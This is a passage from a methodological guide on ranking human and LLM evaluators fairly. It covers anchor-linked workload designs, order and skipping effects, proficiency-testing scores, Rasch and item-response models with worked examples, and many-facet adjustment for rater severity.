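Under random assignment, no evaluator receives systematically harder work, so even plain success rates are fair on average, but some evaluators will still draw easier items by chance. If half the items in a large pool are easy (90% right) and half are hard (40% right), the chance mix in a draw of 50 items typically moves an evaluator's score by about 3.5 points in either direction. If rough difficulties are known in advance, the organiser can remove most of this variation by drawing a fixed number of items from each difficulty band.

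Random assignment also creates overlap, but the overlap shrinks as the pool grows. Two evaluators who each judge 70 items from a pool of 120 will share about 41 items (70 × 70 / 120). If the pool contains 12,000 items, they will share fewer than one on average.

Linked blocks solve this by giving everyone a common set of items, called anchors, and dividing the other items among the evaluators. Any two people then share at least the anchors, however large the pool. The organiser has to prepare good anchors and keep them secret, and each anchor takes time that could have gone to a new item. The anchors should cover a similar range of subjects and difficulty to the whole test. If they are all so easy that everybody gets them right, they link the evaluators but provide almost no information about the gap between groups.

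Free choice, in which evaluators pick their own items, is the cheapest design to run. It can attract many volunteers and lets specialists work on what they know. But the organiser can't control how much the evaluators' items overlap, and people's choices are often related to how well they expect to do.

### A design for 12 evaluators and 120 items

Suppose the organiser sets aside 20 of the 120 items as anchors and divides the other 100 at random into four blocks of 25, called P, Q, R and S. Everyone judges the anchors and two blocks. There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four, so each combination goes to two evaluators:

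| Evaluators | Items besides the 20 anchors |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | P and Q |
| 3 and 4 | P and R |
| 5 and 6 | P and S |
| 7 and 8 | Q and R |
| 9 and 10 | Q and S |
| 11 and 12 | R and S |

Each evaluator judges 20 + 25 + 25 = 70 different items. Every anchor receives 12 verdicts and every other item receives six. Evaluator 1 shares all 70 items with evaluator 2, 45 items with each of evaluators 3 to 10, and only the 20 anchors with evaluators 11 and 12. The same pattern holds for everyone else.

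The organiser should assign evaluators to rows at random and shuffle the items separately for each person, so that anchors appear throughout the session and look like any other item. Each evaluator also sees five items a second time, unannounced and at least 20 places after their first appearance. Each evaluator therefore gives 75 verdicts, for a total of 900, which takes 150 hours at ten minutes per verdict. The full design would take 240 hours even without repeats.

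Twenty shared anchor items are too few to compare evaluators 1 and 12 directly. If each is right about 70% of the time, the difference between their anchor scores has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A statistical model can compare them more precisely, because evaluators 3 to 10 have each judged one of evaluator 1's blocks and one of evaluator 12's, and their verdicts help show which blocks are harder. These overlaps would also keep all the evaluators connected if the organiser had to discard every anchor, which would not be true if each person judged only one block.

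The hidden repeats measure self-consistency. Suppose an evaluator gives the same right-or-wrong verdict on 85% of repeated items, and the two attempts are independent. Their accuracy can be at most about 92%, because someone who is right 92% of the time on every item would agree with themselves on 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of them. Five repeats are too few to calculate this for one person, but the 60 repeats across the panel give a useful average. Comparing individuals would take perhaps 20 or more repeats each.

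High self-consistency does not prove accuracy. An evaluator may remember the first verdict, and an LLM judge with its randomness turned off may repeat the same mistake every time. A design based mainly on repeats also requires many more readings. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* analysed data from designs with and without repeats. In the design without repeats, 107 radiologists each read 60 cases, half with AI assistance and half without. In the design with repeats, 33 radiologists read 60 cases under four conditions, with and without AI assistance and with and without the patient's history. The repeated readings remove differences between cases from the comparison, but they require four readings of each case instead of one.

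### Order effects within a session

Shuffling matters because people learn the task, get tired or start to hurry as they work. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports how long 24 people spent on successive items when deciding whether a code scanner's security warnings were real or false alarms. Participants used an older and a newer version of a tool that explains the warnings, with 15 minutes and a set of five warnings for each version.

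Participants took a median of 5.1 minutes on the first warning in a set, then 3.7, 2.5 and 1.2 minutes on the next three. A ranking by speed would therefore favour whoever got a given item late in the session. Practice probably explains some of this fall, but the time limit exaggerates it. Participants made only 124 of the 240 possible decisions, so the later figures come disproportionately from people who worked quickly enough to reach those warnings. Those who reached a fourth warning also had little time left for it.

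The study also shows that sets matched on visible features can still differ in difficulty. The researchers had balanced the two sets on the type of security weakness, the intended mix of real and false warnings, and the length and complexity of the code. Accuracy was still 41% on one set and 64% on the other. The two versions of the tool differed much less, with average accuracies of 46% and 53%, and that difference was not statistically significant. If everyone had used the old version on the harder set and the new version on the easier one, the new version would have seemed much better, mostly because its items were easier.

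Johnson and colleagues avoided this by counterbalancing, which means varying the order between people so that order effects cancel out. Each participant used both versions and saw both sets, and four groups covered every combination of which version came first and which set went with it. Counterbalancing works less well in small groups. In an earlier study with 20 people, the ten who started with the researchers' prototype were right 52% of the time with it and 56% with a rival product. The ten who started with the rival were right 30% and 24% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to order, but the second group did worse with both products, so it may have contained weaker evaluators.

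A few unscored practice items at the start would reduce the effect of learning. A time limit per item, instead of one for the whole session, would prevent slow evaluators from running out of time before they reach the later items. For LLM judges, the easiest solution is to start each item in a fresh conversation, so that earlier items cannot influence later verdicts.

### When evaluators choose or skip items

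Suppose an evaluator receives 100 items, feels sure about 60 and gets 51 of those right. The evaluator would get 19 of the other 40 right, for an overall accuracy of 70%. By skipping those 40, the evaluator scores 51 out of 60, or 85%, and ranks above a rival who answers everything and gets 80% right.

Adjusting for difficulty may not fix this. The 40 skipped items may be no harder than average for other people, in which case the adjustment makes no correction for them. They are hard for this particular evaluator, but the data don't show it because the evaluator never gave verdicts on them.

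Most models deal with gaps by assuming that answers are "missing at random", meaning that, given the recorded answers, the chance that an answer is missing does not depend on what it would have been. This is plausible when an evaluator misses a batch because of illness, and it holds by design when the organiser leaves items out at random. It also holds when the organiser gives harder items to people who have done well so far, provided that the decision uses only recorded results and the model includes those results. The assumption fails when evaluators skip items they expect to get wrong. Merkle and colleagues considered it unlikely to hold for their full set of forecasting data.

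The simplest remedy is to assign items and require an answer to each. If skipping has to be allowed, the organiser should record which items each person was offered and which they answered. A skipped right-or-wrong item can then count as half a correct answer, the average result of a coin flip. In the example, this gives 51 + 20 = 71 out of 100, close to the true 70%. When a buyer would welcome an "I don't know", reporting the share of items answered alongside the accuracy on them is more informative.

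### What near-random assignment reveals about radiologists

Sometimes everyday work already assigns cases almost at random. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) uses this to compare radiologists who checked different patients' chest X-rays for pneumonia at American veterans' hospitals. Which radiologist reads an X-ray there depends largely on who is on duty, so radiologists working in the same hospital at similar times see similar patients on average. The researchers can therefore assume that the average difficulty is the same, which lets them compare radiologists who haven't read the same X-rays.

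The researchers knew how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia. They also estimated how often each one missed it, by counting patients who were sent home without a diagnosis of pneumonia but received one soon afterwards. These two numbers can show that one radiologist is better than another, even if nobody knows how many patients had pneumonia.

Suppose radiologist G diagnoses pneumonia in 8% of patients and misses it in another 1%, while H diagnoses it in 11% and misses it in 2%. Let *s* be the percentage of patients who really have pneumonia. Near-random assignment makes *s* the same for both radiologists.

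G: correct diagnoses = *s* − 1, so false alarms = 8 − (*s* − 1) = 9 − *s*

H: correct diagnoses = *s* − 2, so false alarms = 11 − (*s* − 2) = 13 − *s*

Whatever *s* is, H's false alarms exceed G's by 4% of all patients, and H also misses more cases. A lower threshold for diagnosing pneumonia would explain the extra false alarms, but it should also have led to fewer misses, so H must be less skilled.

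The real data showed this pattern, as radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases. Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. Their model suggests that radiologists regard a miss as worse than a false alarm, so less skilled radiologists sensibly compensate by diagnosing more readily.

The same method could work for AI evaluators if a queue sends each new case to whoever is free. The organiser would need to check that evaluators received similar cases, and to follow up the cases they passed. If a manager diverts difficult cases to a trusted evaluator, the assumption that everyone faces the same average difficulty fails. Even with good random assignment, the method cannot always rank evaluators. If H had more false alarms but fewer misses, the difference could reflect skill, threshold or both, and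 separating them would need further assumptions.

### Proficiency testing as a working model

Chemistry laboratories have long used a similar procedure, called proficiency testing, to check whether their measurements are reliable. An organiser sends portions of the same material, such as water containing a known amount of lead, to many laboratories. Each laboratory measures its portion and reports the result by a deadline. *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) sets out rules that would suit a test of AI evaluators well. The organiser keeps the correct value secret until the deadline, rejects late results and does not let participants correct or withdraw submitted results. Reports identify the laboratories only by code.

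Two international standards cover this work. ISO/IEC 17043 (2023) sets requirements for the competence and impartiality of the organisers, and ISO 13528 covers the statistics. The three-year changeover from the 2010 edition of ISO/IEC 17043 ended on 31 May 2026, according to ILAC's *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023*.

The usual score is the *z*-score:

*z* = (reported value − assigned value) / σ

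The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the truth, and σ is the size of error acceptable for the intended use. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment* explains that, under ISO 13528, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score of 3 or more, or −3 or less, is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is questionable.

Suppose several evaluators estimate how often a chatbot gives wrong advice about drug doses. The organiser's assigned value is 12%, and buyers need estimates with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. An evaluator who reports 17% gets *z* = (17 − 12)/2 = 2.5, which counts as questionable. If the assigned value itself has a standard error of 1 point, the organiser should include that in the denominator. This modified score, *z*′, is 5/√(2² + 1²) = 2.24.

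A third version, the zeta score, replaces σ with the evaluator's own stated uncertainty. If the evaluator claims a standard error of 3 points, zeta is 5/√(3² + 1²) = 1.58, which counts as satisfactory. Zeta scores help check whether evaluators know how uncertain they are, but ranking by zeta would reward them for claiming to be very uncertain. Thompson and colleagues advise organisers not to issue zeta scores without a special reason.

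They also warn against taking σ from the spread of the participants' own results, because about 95% of participants would then appear acceptable in every round, even if none was accurate enough for the work. All these scores require a measured quantity, so they do not apply directly to single right-or-wrong verdicts.

Everyone must also receive the same material. Thompson and colleagues describe a check that the variation between portions is small compared with σ. The equivalent for AI is to give all evaluators the same saved transcripts. If they question a live chatbot, they may get different replies to the same prompt and so judge different items.

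Proficiency testing is a better model for assigning work than for ranking. Thompson and colleagues advise against ranking laboratories by *z*-score, because ranks vary much more from round to round than the scores do. Among ten equally good laboratories, the winner of one round has a 10% chance of winning the next. A ranking of AI evaluators needs many more items than a typical proficiency-testing round provides.

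Laboratories also use their results to attract customers, which encourages them to take special care with test samples. Thompson and colleagues say that organisers can rarely detect this. Organisers can disguise some samples as a normal customer's order. A buyer of AI evaluations can do the same by hiding anchors in ordinary paid work.

### When anchors leak

Anchors become less useful once evaluators know the answers. People may discuss the items, or the items may enter an LLM judge's training data. Suppose a group would normally get 60% of the 20 anchors right but has learned the answers to five. It then gets 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 14 right, or 70%. A model that doesn't account for the leak will overestimate the group's ability. If the group also has its own block of items, the model will overestimate that block's difficulty, because the group's score on it didn't rise with its anchor score. This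 moves honest members of the group up the ranking too.

An organiser can look for anchors that have become much easier for one group while the other anchors have not, remove them and recalculate the ranking. This fails if most of the anchors have leaked, because the change then looks like a real improvement by that group. In the design for 12 evaluators, the organiser can recalculate the ranking without any anchors and see whether it changes much.

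To discourage collusion, Thompson and colleagues recommend that organisers avoid reusing materials in ways participants could recognise. Such a strict rule is possible because each round compares laboratories on the same material. A ranking that continues over months needs some repeated anchors, so the organiser has to retire them gradually. For example, the organiser can limit how many times each anchor appears and include its replacement in the same session at least once before retiring it. The organiser can then estimate the new anchor's difficulty while the old ones still fix the scale.

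## Adjusting right-or-wrong verdicts for difficulty

The simplest adjustment compares each verdict with how other evaluators did on the same item. More complex methods estimate every evaluator's ability and every item's difficulty together. They can handle workloads where the simple method fails, but they need more data and more assumptions.

### Subtracting the item's average

Each verdict scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, minus the share of other evaluators who got the item right. If 90% of them got it right, a correct verdict scores 0.1 and a wrong one scores −0.9. If 40% did, the scores are 0.6 and −0.4. An evaluator's difficulty-adjusted score is the average over all their items.

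This is enough to repair the reversal in the first worked example, where A was right on 80% of a mostly easy workload and B on 63% of a mostly hard one. Suppose a larger panel got 92.5% of the easy cases and 47.5% of the hard cases right:

A: 80% − (0.8 × 92.5% + 0.2 × 47.5%) = −3.5 points

B: 63% − (0.2 × 92.5% + 0.8 × 47.5%) = +6.5 points

The method assumes that the groups judging different items are about equally good. Suppose a strong group judges block P and gets 80% right, while a weaker group judges block Q and gets 60% right. Someone in the weaker group who gets 65% of Q right is 5 points above the item averages, and so outranks a typical member of the strong group, whose adjusted score is 0. We cannot tell from the item averages alone whether Q is harder or had weaker judges.

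### One effect per evaluator and one per item

The additive model deals with this by giving evaluators and items separate effects:

chance of a correct verdict = overall average + evaluator's effect + item's effect

Suppose both groups also judged the same anchor items, on which the strong group got 85% right and the weaker group 65%. The strong group is therefore 20 points better. Each group did 5 points worse on its own block than on the anchors, so the blocks are equally hard. The person who got 65% of Q right is therefore 15 points below a typical member of the strong group.

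With many overlapping workloads, software estimates the effects by least squares, which minimizes the total squared gap between predictions and verdicts. It can do this by computing difficulty-adjusted scores from the item averages, using those scores to correct the averages for who judged each item, and repeating until the numbers stop changing. Subtracting the item's average is roughly the first round.

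The additive model assumes that a better evaluator has the same lead, in percentage points, on every item. That can't be true near the ends of the scale. If a weak evaluator gets 90% of easy items right, one who is 20 points better would have to get 110%. In the example, B leads A by 5 points on easy cases and 15 on hard ones, so a single number cannot describe B's lead on both.

### The Rasch model

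The Rasch model replaces percentages with log-odds. If *p* is the chance of a correct verdict, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the model sets their natural logarithm equal to ability minus difficulty:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

The unit is called a logit. A lead of one logit raises an evaluator's chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 73%, but from 90% to only 96%, so predictions never pass 100%. On this scale, B's lead over A is 0.75 logits on easy cases and 0.61 on hard ones, which are close enough for one number to summarize fairly.

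When everybody judges the same items, the Rasch model ranks evaluators in the same order as the plain success rate does, because an evaluator's estimated ability depends only on how many items they got right.

### Discrimination and guessing

The two-parameter model lets items differ in discrimination as well as difficulty:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

Suppose the strong evaluator in the earlier example has an ability of 1, the average one 0 and the weak one −1. The sharp item, which they get right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, then has a discrimination of 2.2. The equally difficult vague item, which they get right 55%, 50% and 45% of the time, has a discrimination of 0.2. The model weights each correct verdict by the item's discrimination when it estimates ability, so a correct verdict on the sharp item counts 11 times as much as one on the vague item. One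 sharp item gives as much information about an average evaluator's ability as roughly 120 vague ones.

This would solve the problem of evaluators who receive mostly vague items, if the discrimination estimates were accurate. But a discrimination is a slope, which takes many more verdicts to estimate than an average. Using discriminations also means that two evaluators with the same number right on the same items can get different ability estimates, which may be hard to explain to the one who ranks lower.

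Most statisticians would add a parameter if it made the model fit better. In the Rasch tradition, as *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes it, the data should fit the model, and poor fit is information about the items, the raters or the concept the test is supposed to measure. If an item has unusually low discrimination, someone following this tradition would inspect the item rather than give it less weight.

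Recent evidence gives some practical support to the simpler Rasch model. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted both models to just over 100 language models' answers to translated tests. On a maths test in 11 languages, the order of items by difficulty agreed moderately across languages (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the order by discrimination hardly agreed (0.19). They then used each model to pick the most informative half of a general-knowledge test. The ranking of language models on the Rasch model's half correlated almost perfectly with the ranking on the full test, compared with 0.83 for the two-parameter model's half. On the maths test the gap was small (0.97 against 0.95). The two-parameter model usually fitted the answers within a language better, so a better fit did not guarantee a more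 dependable selection.

Guessing is a bigger problem for right-or-wrong verdicts than either model admits. Both predict that a weak enough evaluator will get almost nothing right, but someone who flips a coin between "safe" and "unsafe" gets half. A three-parameter model adds a floor:

*p* = floor + (1 − floor) × (the two-parameter model's chance)

With a floor of 50%, an evaluator whose ability equals the item's difficulty is right 75% of the time. Land and Bikel, whose method for finding wrong answer keys was mentioned earlier, first estimated abilities with the floor fixed at 50% or 25%, depending on the number of options.

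Ignoring the guessing floor can create effects that aren't there. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) studied 1,000 language models on MMLU, a four-option test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. On science and maths questions that needed more reasoning, performance seemed to drop much more for stronger models than for weaker ones, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and this sensitivity. But answers simulated with a 25% floor and no such effect gave a correlation of −0.90. The weaker models had looked stable because they were already close to guessing. Once the analysis accounted for the floor, only a small effect remained.

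### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Ability and difficulty are both unknown at the start, and each is needed to estimate the other. Wright and Douglas, in *Best Procedures For Sample-Free Item Analysis*, describe a widely used solution for the Rasch model, which alternates between them:

1. Give each evaluator a starting ability based on their success rate, and each item a starting difficulty based on its failure rate.
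2. Hold the abilities fixed. Change each item's difficulty until the predicted number of correct verdicts on it equals the actual number.
3. Shift all the difficulties by the same amount so that their average is zero.
4. Hold the difficulties fixed, and change each evaluator's ability in the same way.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the numbers barely change, usually after three or four rounds.

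Step 3 fixes a zero for the scale, since adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. The organiser can put the zero at the average difficulty, at the average ability, or wherever it keeps a set of anchors at their previous values. The two-parameter model also needs a fixed unit, since doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the discriminations would leave the predictions unchanged too. Land and Bikel fixed both the zero and the unit by pulling the average of the abilities towards 0 and their standard deviation towards 1. These choices do not affect the ranking within one analysis, but an ability of 0.8 means the same thing in two analyses only if anchors tie their scales together.

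Estimating abilities and difficulties together also spreads the estimates too widely. Wright and Douglas found that, in a test of *L* items, multiplying the estimated difficulties by (*L* − 1)/*L* removes nearly all of the excess spread. With 20 items this is a 5% correction, but with two items the uncorrected estimates are twice as large as they should be. Adding evaluators does not help, because each one adds another ability to estimate. AI evaluation often involves thousands of items and only a handful of evaluators. Because the Rasch model treats items and evaluators symmetrically, the estimated gaps between evaluators are too wide in that case.

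The main alternative treats abilities as draws from a bell curve and estimates the difficulties by averaging over that curve, without estimating each person's ability. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, a review of the statistics behind these models, regard this approach as the more widely accepted, and note that the two converge as the numbers of evaluators and items both grow. The bell curve adds an assumption about how abilities are distributed, and when the organiser uses it to score individuals, it pulls those with few verdicts towards the middle of the ranking.

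For now, an organiser has to learn how hard an item is mainly from how evaluators do on it, because predictions from its text are weak. Paquin and Jain tried to predict the difficulty of MMLU questions this way. Nine measures of complexity, such as sentence structure and rare words, explained about 3% of the variation in difficulty between questions not used to fit the prediction. A language model given the whole question and its options explained 13%.

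### A Rasch example by hand

Suppose the organiser knows from earlier rounds how difficult eight items are. For each item, the evaluator must name the specific flaw in a reply, so lucky guesses are rare. Evaluator A judges two items of difficulty −1 and two of difficulty 0, and gets three of the four right. Evaluator B judges two items of difficulty 1 and two of difficulty 2, and gets two of the four right.

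An evaluator's estimated ability is the value at which the expected number of correct verdicts equals the actual number. For A, that means solving:

2/(1 + e^(−(ability + 1))) + 2/(1 + e^(−ability)) = 3

If the first guess at A's ability is 0, A has a 73% chance on each easier item and 50% on each harder one. The expected total is then 2.46, which is 0.54 too low. The next guess is the current guess plus this shortfall divided by the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four items. That sum is 0.89, so the next guess is 0.60, which raises the expected total to 2.96. Another step gives 0.66.

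Estimating B's ability requires no iteration. At an ability of 1.5, halfway between the two difficulties, B has a 62% chance of getting each item of difficulty 1 right and a 38% chance for each item of difficulty 2, for an expected total of exactly 2.

The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the same sum of *p*(1 − *p*), computed at the final estimate. The sum is 0.72 for A and 0.94 for B.

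| Evaluator | Item difficulties | Success rate | Ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1, 0, 0 | 75% | 0.66 | 1.18 |
| B | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.03 |

B ranks higher despite the lower success rate. Under the model, B has an 82% chance of succeeding on an item with a difficulty of 0, and A has a 66% chance.

However, four items each cannot settle the order. B's lead is 0.84 logits and its standard error is √(1.18² + 1.03²) = 1.57, so a 95% interval runs from about −2.2 to 3.9. If B had got one more item wrong, B's ability would have been 0.34 and A would have ranked first. With the same mix of items and the same success rates, each would need to judge about 54 items before a lead of this size reached the usual 95% standard. (A larger field also needs intervals for the ranks themselves.)

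The kind of item matters too. If these had been safe-or-unsafe verdicts, random guessing would also have got two out of four right on average, and guessing on hard items would have raised B's estimated ability under the plain Rasch model.

These standard errors also treat the difficulties as exact. *The Variance of Rasch Ability Estimates From Partially-Known Item Parameters* (Mislevy, 1992) gives a formula for the variance added when the difficulties are estimates. This added variance shrinks as more people are used to measure the items. Wright and Douglas found random errors in difficulty fairly harmless. In typical test designs, they could be as large as one logit before they distorted abilities by 0.1, because random errors partly cancel over a whole test. Errors in the same direction don't cancel. If all of B's items were one logit easier than the organiser believed, B's ability would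 fall by the full logit, to 0.50, and A would rank higher. Good links between workloads therefore matter more than precise difficulties for single items.

### Perfect scores and zero scores

If A had got all four items right, A's estimated ability would have been infinite, because a higher ability always makes four correct verdicts more likely. Four wrong verdicts would give an estimate of minus infinity. An item's difficulty estimate has the same problem if everybody gets the item right or everybody gets it wrong.

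Wright and Douglas drop such evaluators and items before fitting. This can take several passes, since removing one evaluator may leave an item that everyone else got right. Dropping items does little harm. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items (8% of the total) on which all the general-purpose models gave the same answer. But it is strange to drop evaluators from a ranking, since one with a perfect record may be the best.

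One common fix is to count a perfect score as half an item short. On A's items, 3.5 out of 4 gives an ability of 1.54. The same score on B's items gives 3.54, because each item is two logits harder. A perfect score on the easy items gives about the same ability estimate as B's two out of four on the hard ones. Another fix is to assume beforehand that abilities follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which lowers the 1.54 to 0.86. Both fixes use the same four verdicts, so the gap between 1.54 and 0.86 comes entirely from the choice of fix. It is better to give the evaluator with the perfect score some harder items, or to publish only a lower limit on their ability.

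### A study of LLM graders

In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the Rasch model to language models that mark pupils' short answers to science questions. They gave 17 open models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, two collections of answers that experts had already marked: SciEntsBank, which covers many science topics, and Beetle, which covers basic electricity. For each answer, the model chose one of five labels, such as "correct", "contradictory" or "partially correct or incomplete", and was counted right if its label matched the experts'.

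The researchers treated each pupil's answer as an item. They also added an effect for each grader on each question, because each question had many answers and a grader might be unusually good or bad at that question. They did not estimate discriminations, because that would have added a parameter for every answer, with only 17 graders to estimate it from.

On SciEntsBank, graders' abilities ranged from −1.12 (Qwen3.5 0.8B, right on 20% of answers) to 0.81 (Gemma 3 12B, right on 55%). To check stability, Cong and colleagues split the answers in half at random and estimated abilities from each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.996. When they split the graders instead, the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at only 0.79, as expected when each estimate is based on eight or nine verdicts.

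The adjustment barely changed the order of the graders. Because every grader had marked every answer, the order by ability matched the order by accuracy on SciEntsBank, and only a few near-ties switched places on Beetle. The adjustment did show where each grader failed. Qwen3.5 9B beat OpenChat 3.5 overall on SciEntsBank, by 51% to 45%, but on the hardest fifth of answers Qwen was right 4% of the time and OpenChat 16%. As difficulty rose, the graders also increasingly mislabeled answers of every other kind as "partially correct or incomplete". Overall agreement with the experts shows neither pattern, though both would matter to a buyer who plans to send only doubtful cases to an LLM judge.

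Answers are in the hardest fifth because these same graders got them wrong, so low accuracy there is partly built in. All the graders for which the paper quotes figures scored below the 20% expected from picking one of the five labels at random. They may share a misconception, or some of the experts' labels may be wrong. Qwen and OpenChat also change places, which the plain Rasch model rules out because it predicts that the grader with more ability does better at every level of difficulty.

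Ability on one collection only roughly predicted ability on the other, even though both tasks are marking short science answers. Qwen3.5 0.8B ranked last on SciEntsBank but eighth on Beetle, while OpenChat ranked eighth on SciEntsBank and first on Beetle. The two rankings correlate at about 0.69.

### Checking the assumptions in the residuals

A residual is the verdict, coded 1 for right or 0 for wrong, minus *p*, the predicted chance of being right. Dividing it by √(*p*(1 − *p*)) gives a standardised residual, which measures how surprising each verdict is on a common scale. If an evaluator with an ability of 2 fails an item with a difficulty of −1, the predicted chance of success was 95% and the standardised residual is −4.5. The same failure by an evaluator with an ability of −1 gives a standardised residual of −1.

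Over a whole dataset, standardised residuals should average about 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. Residuals that pass this test can still show problems when the organiser sorts them by subject, group of evaluators, or source. In Cong, Hahn and colleagues' *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), the residuals for human raters and for LLM judges both passed, although the two panels largely found different cases hard.

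Suppose a model that gives each evaluator a single ability predicts that one evaluator will get 70% right on both medicine and law, but the evaluator gets 82% and 58%. The residuals average +0.12 on medicine and −0.12 on law, and cancel overall. With 50 items in each subject, chance often produces gaps of 6 or 7 points, so one such evaluator proves little. If many evaluators show the same split, a single ability is not enough. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), a method for scoring open-ended answers, looks for such splits by comparing the two strongest shared patterns in the correlations between residuals.

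It is unclear how much this matters for language models. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that one ability may be enough because the models all learn mainly by predicting internet text. Paquin and Jain tested the idea by giving each model one ability for science and maths and another for everything else. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, and using both predicted hidden answers better than using one. The improvement was statistically clear but tiny, raising the probability given to a typical answer by about 0.03% across roughly 700,000 hidden answers. Most models had nearly equal abilities, though a few that were tuned for reasoning were much better at science and maths.

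LLM judges may be more specialised. Land and Bikel included six reward models, which are trained to score replies by how much people would like them. These models did better than their own average on tests of preference and worse on factual questions, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 of the standard deviation across all the models. Differences of that size can change the order of a close ranking, so a buyer who needs factual checking should ask for a separate estimate of factual ability. Human experts from different professions probably differ more.

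The model uses the same difficulty for every group, but an item can be harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Test makers call this differential item functioning. Suppose chemists and programmers are equally able on the rest of the test, and the model predicts that 65% of each group will get an item right, but 85% of the chemists and 45% of the programmers do. The item's average residual is zero, so the organiser won't see the problem until they separate the groups and find residuals of +0.20 for chemists and −0.20 for programmers.

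Dhar and colleagues looked for it between languages. They first picked the quarter of items whose difficulty rank changed least across languages, and used these as anchors to line up each language's scale with English. They did this because a language model may simply be weaker in Swahili, which makes every item harder there even if no individual item is flawed. They then tested whether each remaining item was still harder or easier than in English. The instability came from particular items rather than a uniform effect of each language, so an organiser can often fix it by replacing or separately calibrating a few translations. If nearly all items favour one group, however, an organiser cannot tell from such a comparison whether the test is unfair or the group is more able.

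An item that shows a group difference isn't always bad, since the difference may reflect a skill the buyer needs. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly warns that an item whose results barely track the total score may be valid but measure something different. An expert should read the item before the organiser deletes it.

**No dependence between items.** Ten questions about the same transcript are not independent, because an evaluator who misunderstands the transcript may get most of them wrong. Evaluators who do unexpectedly well on one of these questions also tend to do unexpectedly well on the others, so the questions' residuals are correlated. The usual check, Yen's Q3, is the correlation between two items' residuals across all evaluators. *CalibratedRubric* calls it the appropriate check for items that come from the same output, but reports no results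 from it.

Dependence mainly makes the ranking look more certain than it is. Suppose an evaluator judges 50 items, five from each of ten transcripts, and the evaluator's residuals on the same transcript correlate at 0.3. The variance of the evaluator's average is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what the model assumes. The true standard error is about 1.48 times the stated one, and the 50 items carry about as much information as 23 independent ones. The organiser can use fewer questions per transcript, add an effect for each evaluator on each transcript, as Cong and colleagues did for questions, or compute the margin of error from whole transcripts instead of single items.

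### When the item average is good enough

If every evaluator judges every item, ranking them by plain success rate gives the same order as the Rasch model. If items are assigned at random and each receives many verdicts, subtracting the item's average success rate from each evaluator's result is usually enough. For example, if evaluators' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the random choice of 50 evaluators typically shifts an item's average by only about 1.4 points.

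The design for 12 evaluators is more sensitive to who judges each block. The same six people judge every item in a block, so if they happen to be strong, the whole block looks too easy. This typically shifts a block's average by about 3 points, and adding more items per block would not reduce the shift. The additive model corrects for this using the overlaps between blocks. It gives nearly the same order as the Rasch model when most success rates are between about 20% and 80%, because log-odds are nearly linear in percentages over that range. The Rasch model is safer for workloads that include very easy or very hard items. With only six verdicts on most items, estimating a separate discrimination for each item would mostly add noise.

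Computing all three rankings takes very little work. If they agree, the organiser can publish the item-average version, which anyone can check with a spreadsheet. If an evaluator's position differs by several places between them, the organiser can start by checking which items that person judged and who else judged them.

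## Adjusting graded scores for harsh and lenient raters

Many evaluators, whom testing specialists call raters, give a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, such as rating how harmful a reply is from 1 to 5. One rater's 3 can be another's 4, so a reply's average score depends partly on who scored it. Two red-teamers whose work is equally good can therefore get different totals, and different ranks, if a lenient rater grades one and a harsh rater grades the other.

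*Severity* is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than others for the same work. On a scale where 5 means "very harmful", a severe rater sees less harm than others do, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. The worked examples in this section therefore use a scale where 5 means "safe", so that a severe rater is a harsh one.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Linacre's many-facet Rasch model, published in 1989, extends the Rasch model from right-or-wrong verdicts to graded scores. It compares each score with the next lower one:

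ln(chance of score *k* / chance of score *k* − 1) = quality of the case − severity of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − step *k*

A criterion is one of the things the rater scores, such as factual accuracy or tone, and a difficult criterion is one on which high scores are rare. A step is the extra quality needed to move from one score to the next. A five-point scale has four steps, which can be unequal. For example, raters may move easily from 3 to 4 but hardly ever give a 5. A plain average of the scores treats all the steps as equal.

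All estimates are in logits. If one rater is one logit more severe than another, their odds of giving the same case a 4 instead of a 3 are 37% of the other rater's. The raters' workloads also have to be linked, as before, because otherwise raters who seem harsh may have received worse cases.

### How the correction can reverse two scores

Suppose raters H and L have both scored a set of anchor replies, and the model puts H's severity at 1 and L's at −1. The only criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the four steps are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A reply of quality 0 would average 2.1 from H and 3.9 from L.

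Now H alone scores reply M and gives it a 3, while L alone scores reply N and gives it a 4. The estimated quality of each reply is the value at which the expected score equals the actual score. If *x* is quality minus severity, the chances of the scores 1 to 5 are proportional to:

1, e^(*x* + 1.5), e^(2*x* + 2), e^(3*x* + 1.5), e^(4*x*)

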